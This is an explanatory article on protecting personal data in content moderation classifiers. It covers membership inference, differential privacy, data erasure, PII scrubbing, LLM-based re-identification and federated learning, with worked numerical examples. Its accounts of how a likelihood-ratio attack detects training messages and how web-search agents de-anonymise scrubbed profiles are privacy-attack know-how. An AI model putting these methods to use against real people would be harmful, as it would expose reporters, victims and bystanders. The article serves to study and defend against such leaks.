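# Privacy-preserving training and data deletion in content moderation models

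## How moderation models are trained and how they can expose personal data

Content moderation means checking what people post or send on an online service against the law and the service's rules, and acting on violations. Large services carry far more material than their staff can read, so they rely on moderation classifiers, which are models that score a text, image or conversation for how likely it is to break a rule. A classifier learns from examples that someone has already judged, and many examples of abuse, grooming or fraud come from real users' messages. The training set can therefore contain some of the most private material on a service, and traces of it can leak through the finished model.

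### From a report to a threshold

In an invented example, Ana and Ben have a private chat on Messenger, Meta's messaging app, and Ben writes, "Maya is off her meds again. Tell her I'm coming round tonight." Ana reports the message as a threat. End-to-end encryption normally prevents Meta from reading such a chat, but a report sends the company part of it. According to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*, the company reviews up to 30 of the most recent messages in a reported conversation and may also use them to improve its systems for reviewing other reports. Some of those messages will probably be Ana's own replies.

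A reviewer then reads the message and labels it, for example as "violation" or "no violation". Labeling is slow. At Meta, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Models now do some of the labeling. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed system that accepts a model's label when the model is very confident either way and sends the rest to human annotators. Labels that change on appeal go back into the training data, so a user who successfully contests a decision can also supply a training example.

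A training example may include information about the account as well as the labelled message. Liu and colleagues' input format combines the content with the account's username, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier then gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and the service acts when the score reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues set their threshold using a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) to strike a chosen balance between missed violations and false alarms.

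The choice of threshold strongly affects which harmful posts a moderation system misses. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 posts that the social network Bluesky had probably missed. In 22 of them, the image classifier detected the harmful content, with scores from 0.55 to just under the threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were in categories that Bluesky's rules did not use.

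Research in this field often measures a classifier's quality by its F1 score, false positive rate and AUC. In a made-up example, 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier flags 80 of them along with 90 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 80%, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 47%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.59. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, here 90 out of 9,900, or 0.9%. Even at this low rate, more than half the flags are wrong, and a service with 100 million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag about 900,000 of them. AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold for flagging, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC can be high even when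 most flags are wrong, some teams prefer a variant based on precision and recall, as *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) does for video moderation, where violations are rare.

### Four people in one training example

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ben's two sentences contain personal data about at least three people, and the label adds data about a fourth.

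Ben wrote the words, and his account links them to him. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?* that user-generated content is personal information in most moderation systems. It remains personal information if the company replaces the username with a reference number but can still link that number to the user. The label may also be new information about Ben. British law gives extra protection to data about criminal offences, including suspicions and allegations, and this could cover a "threat" label in some circumstances.

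Maya did nothing and may not even have an account, yet the message discloses something about her health. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health as a special category of data, along with sex life, religion, political opinions and several others. A company may process such data only if it meets one of a fixed list of conditions.

The record includes the fact that Ana complained. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises that reporting tools should let people stay anonymous unless their identity is needed to judge the content (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2025, consultation draft). Anonymity is little help in a chat between two people, because if Ben learns that someone reported the message, he knows it was Ana.

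The fourth person whose personal data can be exposed is the reviewer who labels the texts. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that people's identities and beliefs were strongly associated with how toxic they rated a text, so a long record of one reviewer's labels can reveal something about that reviewer's views. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) showed that a model can learn the individual judgments of 5,002 annotators, compared with 18 and 82 in earlier work, and raised annotator privacy as a concern.

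Hardly any of these people agreed to have their data used for training. For voluntary efforts to find illegal content, the EDPB considers a company's "legitimate interests" the most suitable legal basis, which does not require consent. It also holds that data protection duties apply to training a moderation model as well as using it. The GDPR requires a company to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Because of this exception, Maya would quite likely never learn that her data was used.

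The scarcity of harmful examples makes these privacy risks worse. Such examples are a small fraction of traffic and expert labels take months to obtain, so a team has a strong reason to keep every example it gets, and sometimes to train the model on the same one several times. The noisy, ambiguous samples that leak most are also especially useful. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* warns that strict quality filters delete these samples, which a model needs once it is in service.

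### How a score can give away its training data

A classifier outputs only a number, but that number can still reveal information about people's messages. Models tend to give more confident scores to examples from their training data than to similar new ones. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a text submits it to the model and uses the score to judge whether the text was in the training data.

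An attacker needs to have a text beforehand to test whether it was in a training set. This is less of an obstacle with moderation data, because the sender of a reported message already has the text. If Ben can establish that his message to Ana was in a training set built from user reports, he learns that she reported him.

Suppose the service's classifier gives Ben's message a 0.97 probability of being a threat, which is suspiciously high because the wording is ambiguous. Ben also runs it through a reference classifier, a similar model trained on other data, and gets 0.55. A blunt death threat that was never in the training set scores 0.99 on the service's model and 0.98 on the reference. The simplest attack, the loss-based test, uses only the logarithm of the service model's probability. This is −0.03 for Ben's message and −0.01 for the death threat, so the test wrongly picks the death threat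 as the more likely training example. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, corrects for how easy each text is to classify by subtracting the logarithm of the reference model's probability. Ben's message now scores ln 0.97 − ln 0.55 = 0.57, against 0.01 for the death threat. The ambiguous wording doesn't justify the service model's confidence in Ben's message, so memorisation is the likely explanation.

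How well does this work on real models? With the loss-based test, not very well. Novak and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, tried it on two models that sort sentences by sentiment, and the attack reached an AUC of 0.56 on one and 0.58 on the other. (AUC here is the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random outsider.)

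Average attack success rates hide the vulnerable cases. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic study of such attacks. They trained twin classifiers on separate parts of their data and attacked one using the other as the reference. A third classifier, trained on yet other data, was used to select the candidates whose correct labels it gave the lowest probability. On a classifier for detecting users who may need emotional support, the attack recovered 19% of the distress conversations at a 5% false positive rate, 3.5 times what existing attacks managed. Because the attack tests only these hard candidates, the 19% is best read as a rate for ambiguous conversations rather than for the whole training set.

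The pattern held across four language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The attack worked best where the classifier was least confident and was close to random guessing where the classifier was most confident. Subjective categories, such as hate speech and controversial topics, mostly leaked more than drug abuse or financial crime. On a separate task, identifying posts from a depression forum, LiRA alone reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, and adding the selection step raised it to 0.87.

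Duplicating scarce examples made the attack more effective. When Hughes and colleagues fed each training document to the model four times, the attack's AUC on the hard cases rose by 0.14 on average and reached 0.955 in the worst case. Paraphrasing the documents instead lowered the AUC by about 0.1 and still made the classifier more accurate than one trained without the extra examples.

The usefulness of an attack with a 5% false positive rate depends on what the attacker already believes. Someone who tests 10,000 conversations, 100 of which were in the training set, would find 19 of those 100 and wrongly flag 495 others, which makes the results nearly useless. Ben, however, is testing only one message, and he already thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana reported him. If the result is positive, that probability rises to 79%.

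The attacker in the study had two advantages that most outsiders would lack. It received exact probabilities, whereas users of most services learn only that a message has disappeared. Its reference model was also a twin of the target, a closer match than the publicly available safety classifiers an outsider would have to use. Removing the risky examples before training looks unpromising as a defence, because Hughes and colleagues could not distinguish them from ordinary ones by their content. Adding small random noise to the scores worked better, cutting the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points while lowering accuracy by less than one point. However, a determined attacker might be able to average out fresh noise by submitting the same message many times, which the experiment did not test.

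### Four promises that sound alike

A company can promise users that their data stays on the device, that nobody can trace it to a person, that the model reveals little about anyone, or that they can withdraw their data later. Any one of these promises can be true even if the other three are false.

Federated learning aims to keep data on the device. Each client (a phone, say, or one organisation's server) trains the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. A central server combines the updates into a new shared model and repeats the process. Ben's message would never reach Meta's training servers this way, but Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators*, cite studies that reconstructed clients' sensitive information from the updates. The finished model can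 also reveal personal data. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore distinguish input privacy, which means nobody else gets the raw data, from output privacy, which means the result does not reveal that data.

Making data untraceable usually means de-identifying it, which is removing or replacing the details that point to a person. If "Maya" were changed to "[NAME]", a stranger who read the message would learn much less, but the company would still hold the message and Ben would recognise it immediately.

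The promise that a model reveals little covers only the model's output, so a company can keep that promise while storing every report in plain text. The right to withdraw protects people only once they use it. Both need more explanation, because the first rests on a mathematical definition and the second on law.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024) explain it in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* by comparing the output with and without a user's data in the dataset. If the two outputs are very similar, they can reveal little about that user.

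Formally, let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, or in one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any outcome someone might worry about, such as "a model that scores Ben's message above 0.9". Epsilon (ε) limits how much the probability of that outcome can change. With ε = 1, the probability can grow by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, and with ε = 5, by a factor of at most about 148. If training without Ben's message would produce such a model 0.5% of the time, adding the message could raise that to at most 1.4% with ε = 1 and 74% with ε = 5.

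Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure, which Chehbouni and colleagues describe as the probability that data leaks by accident. It should be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one random record out of a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million.

The definition limits how well membership inference can work. Let S be the set of models for which an attack classifies a given record as training data. If the attack wrongly flags 5% of non-members, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ it can correctly flag at most 2.72 × 5%, or 13.6%, of members. The 19% that Hughes and colleagues achieved would be impossible. With ε = 5, the limit comes from applying the same inequality to the attack's negative results, and at 99.4% it rules out almost nothing. An actual attack may fall far short of that limit, so a large ε is a weak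 guarantee but not evidence of a leak. The guarantee also holds whatever anyone later does with the model, as Kurakin and Ponomareva note, so repeated queries cannot weaken it.

An ε is hard to interpret without knowing what it covers. D and D′ differ in a single message under example-level privacy, but in everything one person contributed under user-level privacy. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains that example-level guarantees give weaker protection to people who contribute more records. In the worst case the epsilons add up, so if all 30 messages from Ana's report entered training separately, each with ε = 1, the guarantee for the whole conversation would be ε = 30, a factor of about ten trillion.

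Published privacy guarantees use many different units. A list of real deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things* gives ε = 16 per user per day for the system Apple uses to learn new words for its keyboard suggestions. The US standards agency NIST has issued guidelines for evaluating such guarantees, partly because a vendor may claim that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone.

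With moderation data, a user-level guarantee also requires deciding who counts as the "user". If it is the account that sent a message, the guarantee covers Ben as the sender but does not properly cover Maya, whose illness might come up in messages from five different people.

### Deleting a record and removing its effect

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, sometimes called the right to be forgotten. A person can require an organisation to delete their personal data without undue delay on any of several grounds, including that the organisation no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent the person has since withdrawn. There are exceptions, including for legal claims. The organisation has one month to tell the person what it has done, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. It must normally also notify anyone it gave the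 data to, such as an outside labelling firm, of the deletion.

Maya never gave consent, so she cannot have the message deleted by withdrawing consent. She would first have to know that the message exists, then object to the processing or argue that the company no longer needs the message or had no right to use it. De-identification is meant to protect her, but it can also make deletion harder. If the company can show that it is unable to identify her in the data, it need not act on her request unless she provides information that lets it identify her.

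If she succeeds, the company deletes the message, its label and every copy, but the classifier does not change. For example, a toy model might score any message containing the word "meds" by the share of past messages with that word that reviewers labelled as threats. If they labelled three out of four as threats, including Ben's, the score is 0.75. Without Ben's message it would be two out of three, or 0.67, but the deployed model keeps returning 0.75 until somebody recalculates the score.

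A real classifier has no such simple sum to redo. Each training message slightly changes many parameters, and each change depends on the earlier ones, so the company can't remove the effect of Ben's message by cutting out one part of the model. It can train the model again without the message, or try a machine unlearning method, which takes less computation and alters the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data. If the company does neither, Ben's test will give the same result after the deletion as before it.

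## Removing names and identifiers from reported messages

The most direct way to protect Ana, Ben and Maya is to take their details out of the reports before a classifier trains on them. Suppose a service has a batch of 10,000 reported harassment messages, including these four invented ones:

- "Maya is off her meds again. Tell her I'm coming round tonight."
- "Dana Whitlock lives at 14 Alder Road. Go and say hello."
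- "ring this rat any time, oh double seven double oh, nine hundred, one four two"
- "@kes_87 the whole Tuesday quiz laughs at you"

### Finding identifiers and replacing them

A detector first marks the parts of each message that could identify a person. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, uses fixed patterns to find items such as email addresses and a small model to recognise names. Privacy Filter, a newer detector that OpenAI (2026) released in April 2026, gives every token (a word or part of a word) a label such as "start of a name", "inside an address" or "nothing". It picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that an address is marked as a single item. Its eight categories are names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, web addresses, dates, account numbers and passwords, and a handle such as @kes_87 counts as a name. The model is small enough to run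 on a laptop, so a service can use it without sending its reports to anyone.

In these messages, a good detector would mark "Maya", "Dana Whitlock", "14 Alder Road" and "@kes_87", and perhaps the spelled-out phone number. It would not mark Maya's medication or the Tuesday quiz, because neither fits one of its categories.

The service can then delete what the detector marked, mask it by type, or replace it with false values. Deletion turns the message about Dana into "lives at. Go and say hello." The label is still "violation", so a classifier may learn to associate a friendly phrase with violations. Masking gives "[NAME] lives at [ADDRESS]. Go and say hello", which still shows that somebody published an address. But live messages contain real addresses, so the service should mask new messages using the same detector before scoring them. Unless the service numbers the masks, they also hide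 whether two names refer to the same person, as in "Tell [NAME] that [NAME] is next".

Replacing real names and addresses with false ones might turn a reported message into "Ruth Calder lives at 9 Fenwick Street. Go and say hello." This resembles the messages the model will moderate once deployed, so those don't need masking. Any real name the detector missed is also harder to spot among the false ones. However, a made-up phone number may belong to a stranger, and a random name can make a label wrong if the abuse was about the target's sex or ethnicity. Giving a target the same false name throughout a batch of messages preserves the evidence that many people are attacking one person, but anyone who recognises the target in one message can then identify them in all the others.

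Replacing names with masks or false names can also make a classifier fairer. If forty threats in the batch mention Maya, a classifier trained on the raw text may learn to associate her name with threats. The size of these effects is uncertain because OpenAI's tests measure how many identifiers Privacy Filter finds, not how an abuse classifier performs after training on the scrubbed text.

### When the identifier is the offence

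Hospitals can usually remove names from patient records without losing the medical information, but in moderation the identifier may be what breaks the rule. Without the address, nothing in the message about Dana breaks a rule. A rule against publishing private addresses depends on whose address it is, and a mask shows only that there was an address. "The clinic is at 14 Alder Road" could end up with the same mask. OpenAI has tuned an internal version of Privacy Filter to separate private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence, and a moderation team would need a similar distinction. Threats raise the same problem, because "I'm going to kill Dana" and "I'm going to kill Voldemort" both become "I'm going to kill [NAME]".

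It is therefore safer for reviewers to label the original text before the service scrubs it. OpenAI warns that excessive redaction can remove context that a review needs. However, this order exposes the unredacted messages to reviewers. The training set also needs harmless messages with masked details, such as "The party's at [ADDRESS]", or the classifier may learn to flag every address.

### How many identifiers slip through

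Someone who expects a filter has a reason to write a phone number in words, and the same trick can fool a detector. OpenAI measured Privacy Filter's recall, here the share of identifiers it finds, on several kinds of synthetic text:

| Text | Recall |
|---|---|
| General benchmark | 98% |
| Legal questions and medical consultations | 80% |
| Phone numbers, introduced as such | 92% |
| Phone numbers alone | 32% |
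| Addresses, introduced as such | 41% |
| Addresses alone | 21% |
| Identifiers with odd spacing | 63% |
| Identifiers with digits written as words | 67% |

The 98% figure is a poor guide to performance on harassment reports, where an address may appear without surrounding text and words may be deliberately misspelled. Code words are even harder to detect. In another OpenAI test, the text defined a word such as "marigold" as the name for an account number and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the definition and the number grew. If a group of harassers calls Dana's flat "the lighthouse", a detector that processes one message at a time can't identify the phrase as a reference to her home.

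Other evaluations give lower figures than the general benchmark. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a separate study on 32 datasets, measured 82% recall for Privacy Filter on medical text, against 95% for the general-purpose language model GPT-4o. On medical and legal text, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports 68% to 72% for its own rival detector and 64% to 67% for Privacy Filter. Differences in scoring rules probably explain part of this spread. Results also conflict for non-Latin scripts. OpenAI measured 86% to 92% recall in Arabic, Russian and Mandarin, while *OpenAI Privacy Filter* reports that the detector fails on such scripts.

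Presidio does far worse on disguised text. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7% of disguised identifiers and 2% of partial identifiers. Its recall on the most sensitive items was also 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A service can improve a detector by training it further on the service's own examples. When OpenAI did this with Privacy Filter, using a tenth of the legal and medical dataset, recall on that dataset rose from 80% to 96%. Even at that level, many messages would still contain identifiers, because a message is clean only if the detector finds every identifier in it. If all 10,000 messages had three identifiers each and misses were independent, 95% recall would leave about 86% of the messages clean (0.95³) and about 1,430 with at least one identifier. At 80% recall, only about half would be clean. Getting 99% of them clean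 would require 99.7% recall.

Misses are unlikely to be fully independent, since a writer who disguises one identifier will often disguise the others. More messages would then have every identifier removed than if misses were independent, but each message that failed would expose more identifiers. Complete removal is less likely for someone whom many people mention. If Dana's name appears in twenty messages, a detector with 95% recall has only a 36% chance of catching it every time, again assuming independent misses.

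### Identifying people from what remains

Even a detector that caught every name and identifier would leave clues about the writer in ordinary remarks. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, sex, income and location. They then asked nine language models to guess these attributes from the comments. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time. In one example, a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" revealed that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

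Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which removed the place names it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Among the attributes the tool was supposed to hide, it helped most where people had stated a fact outright. On the hardest clues, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%. The researchers judged the correct answers themselves, and the users never confirmed them. Knowing someone's age and city also does not by itself reveal their name.

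In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people by name after direct identifiers had been removed. They used a language model to remove names, handles and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then gave the agent a summary of each profile. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

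A second experiment instead started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Language models summarised each account, a similarity search produced 100 candidates, and further models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. At a confidence threshold where 99% of the proposed matches were correct, this method found 45.1% of the owners. An adaptation of the best-known earlier method, which compares lists of attributes, found 0.1%.

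Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their accounts, so these success rates are probably too high for people who try to stay hidden, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. The method also works much better when it has more text. In a test that matched Reddit users across film forums, it found 3% of those who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

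One scrubbed message from Ben would therefore give an agent very little information. The training examples that Liu and colleagues describe are riskier because they include the account's bio, country and recent posts with the message. An attacker would need the dataset itself, so the main danger comes from staff, outside labelling firms and thieves.

### Rewriting messages to hide the clues

Language models can also remove the clues they use to infer personal attributes. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess the writer's attributes and explain its reasoning, and a second model rewrite the revealing passages. The models then repeated this on the new text. GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the attributes from the original Reddit comments, 66.3% after a commercial tool had masked them, and 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting.

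Rewriting also preserved meaning better than masking. Participants in a 50-person study rated how well each text kept its meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, giving rewritten texts 0.73 and masked texts 0.47. The score for rewritten texts fell with each round, however, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three. Each round costs under 3.5 cents per comment, so three rounds for the batch of 10,000 would cost less than $1,050.

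GPT-4 had no web search in that test. Li, Wen and Li (2026), *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used 53 real interview transcripts that an AI agent had already traced to particular people. They anonymised each transcript in several ways and had three language models with web search try to identify the speaker again. They measured how useful the anonymised transcripts were by how many facts about the speakers and their views another model could still recover. Their method, AURA, searches the web for details that could identify the speaker, then masks those details and fills the gaps with safer wording.

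| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One simple request to a language model | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting, as in Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Word-by-word changes with differential privacy, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0% |

One simple request protected the speakers almost as well as repeated rewriting and kept far more of the content. AURA protected them best among the methods that left usable text. However, it has no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger agent might identify more people. Identification rates would be lower for ordinary text, because Li and colleagues chose transcripts whose speakers an agent could identify.

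This test measures "usefulness" by the facts recovered from interviews, whereas a moderation classifier learns largely from wording, including slurs, misspellings and tone. A rewriting model might turn "Tell her I'm coming round tonight" into "The writer plans to visit someone this evening", which keeps the fact but loses the threat. Neither study measured this loss. A moderation team could measure it by training one classifier on the original messages and another on the rewritten ones, then testing both on the same live traffic. The team could also avoid rewriting by training on synthetic text, as Google has done for a safety classifier.

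### Pseudonymous and anonymous data

Under the GDPR, data is pseudonymous if connecting it to a person requires additional information that the organisation keeps separately, such as a table linking the pseudonym "Ruth Calder" to Dana Whitlock. Pseudonymous data is still personal data for an organisation that holds the table, and the right to erasure still applies. Anonymous data is not personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to it.

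If a service keeps the original reports, for example to handle appeals, its training copy will usually be only pseudonymous however well the service scrubs it, because it can match each scrubbed message to its original. The table linking false names to real ones does help Dana if she asks for erasure, because the service can use it to find her messages.

Pseudonymised messages may not be personal data for an outside labelling firm, even if they are for the service that sends them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned an EU banking authority that had sent pseudonymised comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people concerned. The authority still had to tell those people about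 the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the authority itself could identify them when it collected the comments. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble the GDPR. By the same reasoning, a service would still have to tell its users about a labelling firm even if the messages were anonymous to that firm.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, also accept that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), this depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, in October 2026 the EU's member states backed keeping the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adding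 standards for pseudonymisation, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

What an organisation can "realistically do" to identify someone changes with technology. When identifying one forum user took an investigator hours, a labelling firm could plausibly argue that nobody would bother. That argument is much weaker now that an AI agent can make the attempt for a few dollars, so a scrubbed dataset that was once anonymous in the firm's hands may have become personal data. Whether a classifier trained on the messages is anonymous is a separate legal question.

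## Training classifiers across devices and servers

A service that collects reported messages has a dataset that someone could misuse, however thoroughly it scrubs them. Federated learning avoids creating that dataset by training the model on the phones or servers that already hold the messages.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones. A central server repeats the following round, often hundreds of times:

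1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends each one the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own labelled messages, often going through them several times.
3. Each client sends back its update, which is the trained model's parameters minus those it received.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result to the model.

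As a formula,

w_new = w_old + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

where w stands for the model's parameters, Δ_k is client k's update, n_k is the number of examples client k trained on, and n is the total across the clients in that round.

Suppose a classifier has one parameter for the word "rat", which starts at 0.40. The higher the parameter, the more likely the classifier is to count a message containing the word as abuse. Three clients take part in training. Ana and Dana mostly see the word used as an insult, while Leo keeps pet rats and mostly sees it used for the animal.

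| Client | Labelled messages | Value after local training | Update | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 1.00 | +0.60 | 10% | +0.06 |
| Dana | 150 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 30% | +0.06 |
| Leo | 300 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 60% | −0.06 |

The contributions add up to +0.06, so the new value is 0.46. A plain average of the three updates would have raised it to 0.63, but Leo has the most influence because he has the most examples. A real update applies the same calculation to thousands or millions of parameters at once.

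McMahan, Moore and their co-authors averaged two separately trained digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, and the resulting model performed poorly. When both models started from the same parameters, the average performed better than either one, which is why every client begins a round with the same model. Training for longer on each phone before averaging also reduces communication. Their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than one that averages after every training step.

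### Clipping updates and adding noise

Federated averaging does not limit how much one client can change the model, so unusual messages on one user's phone could leave a recognisable trace in it. The updates that clients send can also reveal the text used to compute them. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues added differential privacy to federated averaging. *DP-LAC* (2026) calls their version, DP-FedAvg, the de facto algorithm for private federated learning.

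DP-FedAvg first clips each update. If the update's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit C, the client shrinks the whole update until its size is C:

clipped Δ_k = Δ_k · min(1, C / ‖Δ_k‖)

The server then sums the clipped updates and adds random noise with standard deviation z · C, where z is the noise multiplier. Because no client can change the sum by more than C, noise on that scale makes it hard to tell whether any particular client took part. Choosing clients at random each round strengthens the privacy guarantee, and an accounting procedure computes ε from z, the sampling rate and the number of rounds.

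With C = 0.30, Ana's update shrinks from 0.60 to 0.30 and the other two stay the same. DP-FedAvg also caps the number of examples counted in a client's weight. If the cap is 50, all three clients have equal weight and their updates sum to 0.40. With z = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.30. If the server draws −0.15, the noisy sum is 0.25, the average is 0.08, and the parameter rises to 0.48 instead of 0.53.

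In this example the typical noise in the average is 0.10, nearly as large as the average update of 0.13. With 1,000 clients it would be only 0.0003, because the server adds the same amount of noise to a much larger sum. Differential privacy therefore distorts the average much less for a service with many users. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on data from 763,430 users with ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Its accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 17.6% without noise. To achieve this, they included about 5,000 users in each round instead of 100, and training took roughly 60 times as much computation.

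This guarantee is at user level, so it covers everything on Ana's phone. But the server receives each update before adding the noise, so users have to trust whoever runs the server unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

### Harmful tweets on simulated devices

In *Privacy–Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2023, first released in 2022), Leonidou, Kourtellis and colleagues tested training across devices for moderation, on a much smaller scale than the millions of phones a keyboard company can use for next-word prediction. They proposed a browser add-on that would store the posts a user sees, label them with the user's help and train a classifier on the user's own machine. To simulate the add-on's users, they split labelled tweets from earlier research among artificial clients.

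The largest dataset had about 86,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as abusive, hateful or normal. The researchers merged the abusive and hateful tweets into one "harmful" category, which made up 8% of their test set, in line with earlier estimates for Twitter. In the basic experiment, 50 clients with 100 tweets each trained a small neural network for 20 rounds. The researchers repeated this on four other datasets, two of which were too small for 50 clients, and compared each result with central training on the same number of tweets.

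| Dataset | AUC, federated | AUC, central | Accuracy, federated | Accuracy, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.81 | 0.92 | 85% | 92% |
| Sarcastic | 0.66 | 0.75 | 73% | 76% |
| Hateful | 0.61 | 0.79 | 85% | 79% |
| Offensive | 0.78 | 0.92 | 78% | 92% |
| Cyberbullying | 0.80 | 0.91 | 94% | 91% |

Leonidou and colleagues describe their framework's performance as "close to the centralized approach", which is generous. The federated model's AUC is 9 to 18 points below the centralized model's, and on the hateful tweets it is 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

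The accuracy figures are much higher, but accuracy is a weak measure here because a model that never flags anything is 92% accurate when 8% of tweets are harmful. The federated model is more accurate than the central one on two datasets, but its 85% on hateful tweets is below that 92%, and its 94% on cyberbullying is only slightly above it. The study's F1 scores have the same weakness because they average the scores for the harmful and normal classes in proportion to class size. A model that flags nothing would score 0.88, the same as the federated model's score on the abusive tweets.

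The researchers may have calculated AUC from yes-or-no decisions at one threshold, which usually gives a lower figure than using the full range of scores. In one experiment, the model caught 50% of harmful tweets and, judging by its precision, left about 99% of normal tweets alone. An AUC calculated at one threshold equals the average of those two rates, which is 74.5%, and the reported AUC is 74%. Another experiment shows the same match. If they did calculate AUC this way, choosing a better threshold might close part of the gap with central training.

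More data did little to close the gap. Giving each of the 50 clients 1,000 tweets instead of 100 raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.83, and ten clients with 1,000 tweets each also reached 0.81. Training for longer with more clients helped somewhat more. The AUC reached 0.85 with 100 rounds and 628 clients to choose from.

All these results depend on half of each client's tweets being harmful, which would be very unusual for a real person. When only 10% of each client's tweets were harmful, the federated AUC was 0.74 and the central AUC was 0.90. Training on balanced data also produces more false positives, which AUC only partly reflects. In a set of 10,000 tweets with 800 harmful ones, the model trained on 10% harmful data would catch 400 and wrongly flag about 90, while the model trained on balanced data would catch 616 and wrongly flag about 920.

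The clients were also more alike than real ones would be. Within each experiment, all had the same number of tweets and the same share of harmful ones, and all stayed available throughout. Even the test of supposedly uneven data gave every client the same 10:90 ratio. McMahan, Moore and their co-authors treat large differences between clients as a defining feature of federated learning, because a phone's data reflects one person's habits. Real clients would include people like Leo, whose friends use ordinary words in unusual ways, and people who see no abuse for months.

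### The cost of noise with 628 clients

To test differential privacy, Leonidou and colleagues split the abusive-tweet dataset among 628 clients with 100 tweets each, the most clients the dataset allowed. The third column below gives the noise in the average update as a percentage of the clipping limit, calculated from their settings.

| Privacy level | Average clients per round | Noise in the average update | AUC |
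|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 23–66 | 0% | about 0.85 |
| ε = 5 | 66 | 1.7% | 0.80 |
| ε = 3 | 25 | 3.5% | 0.75 |
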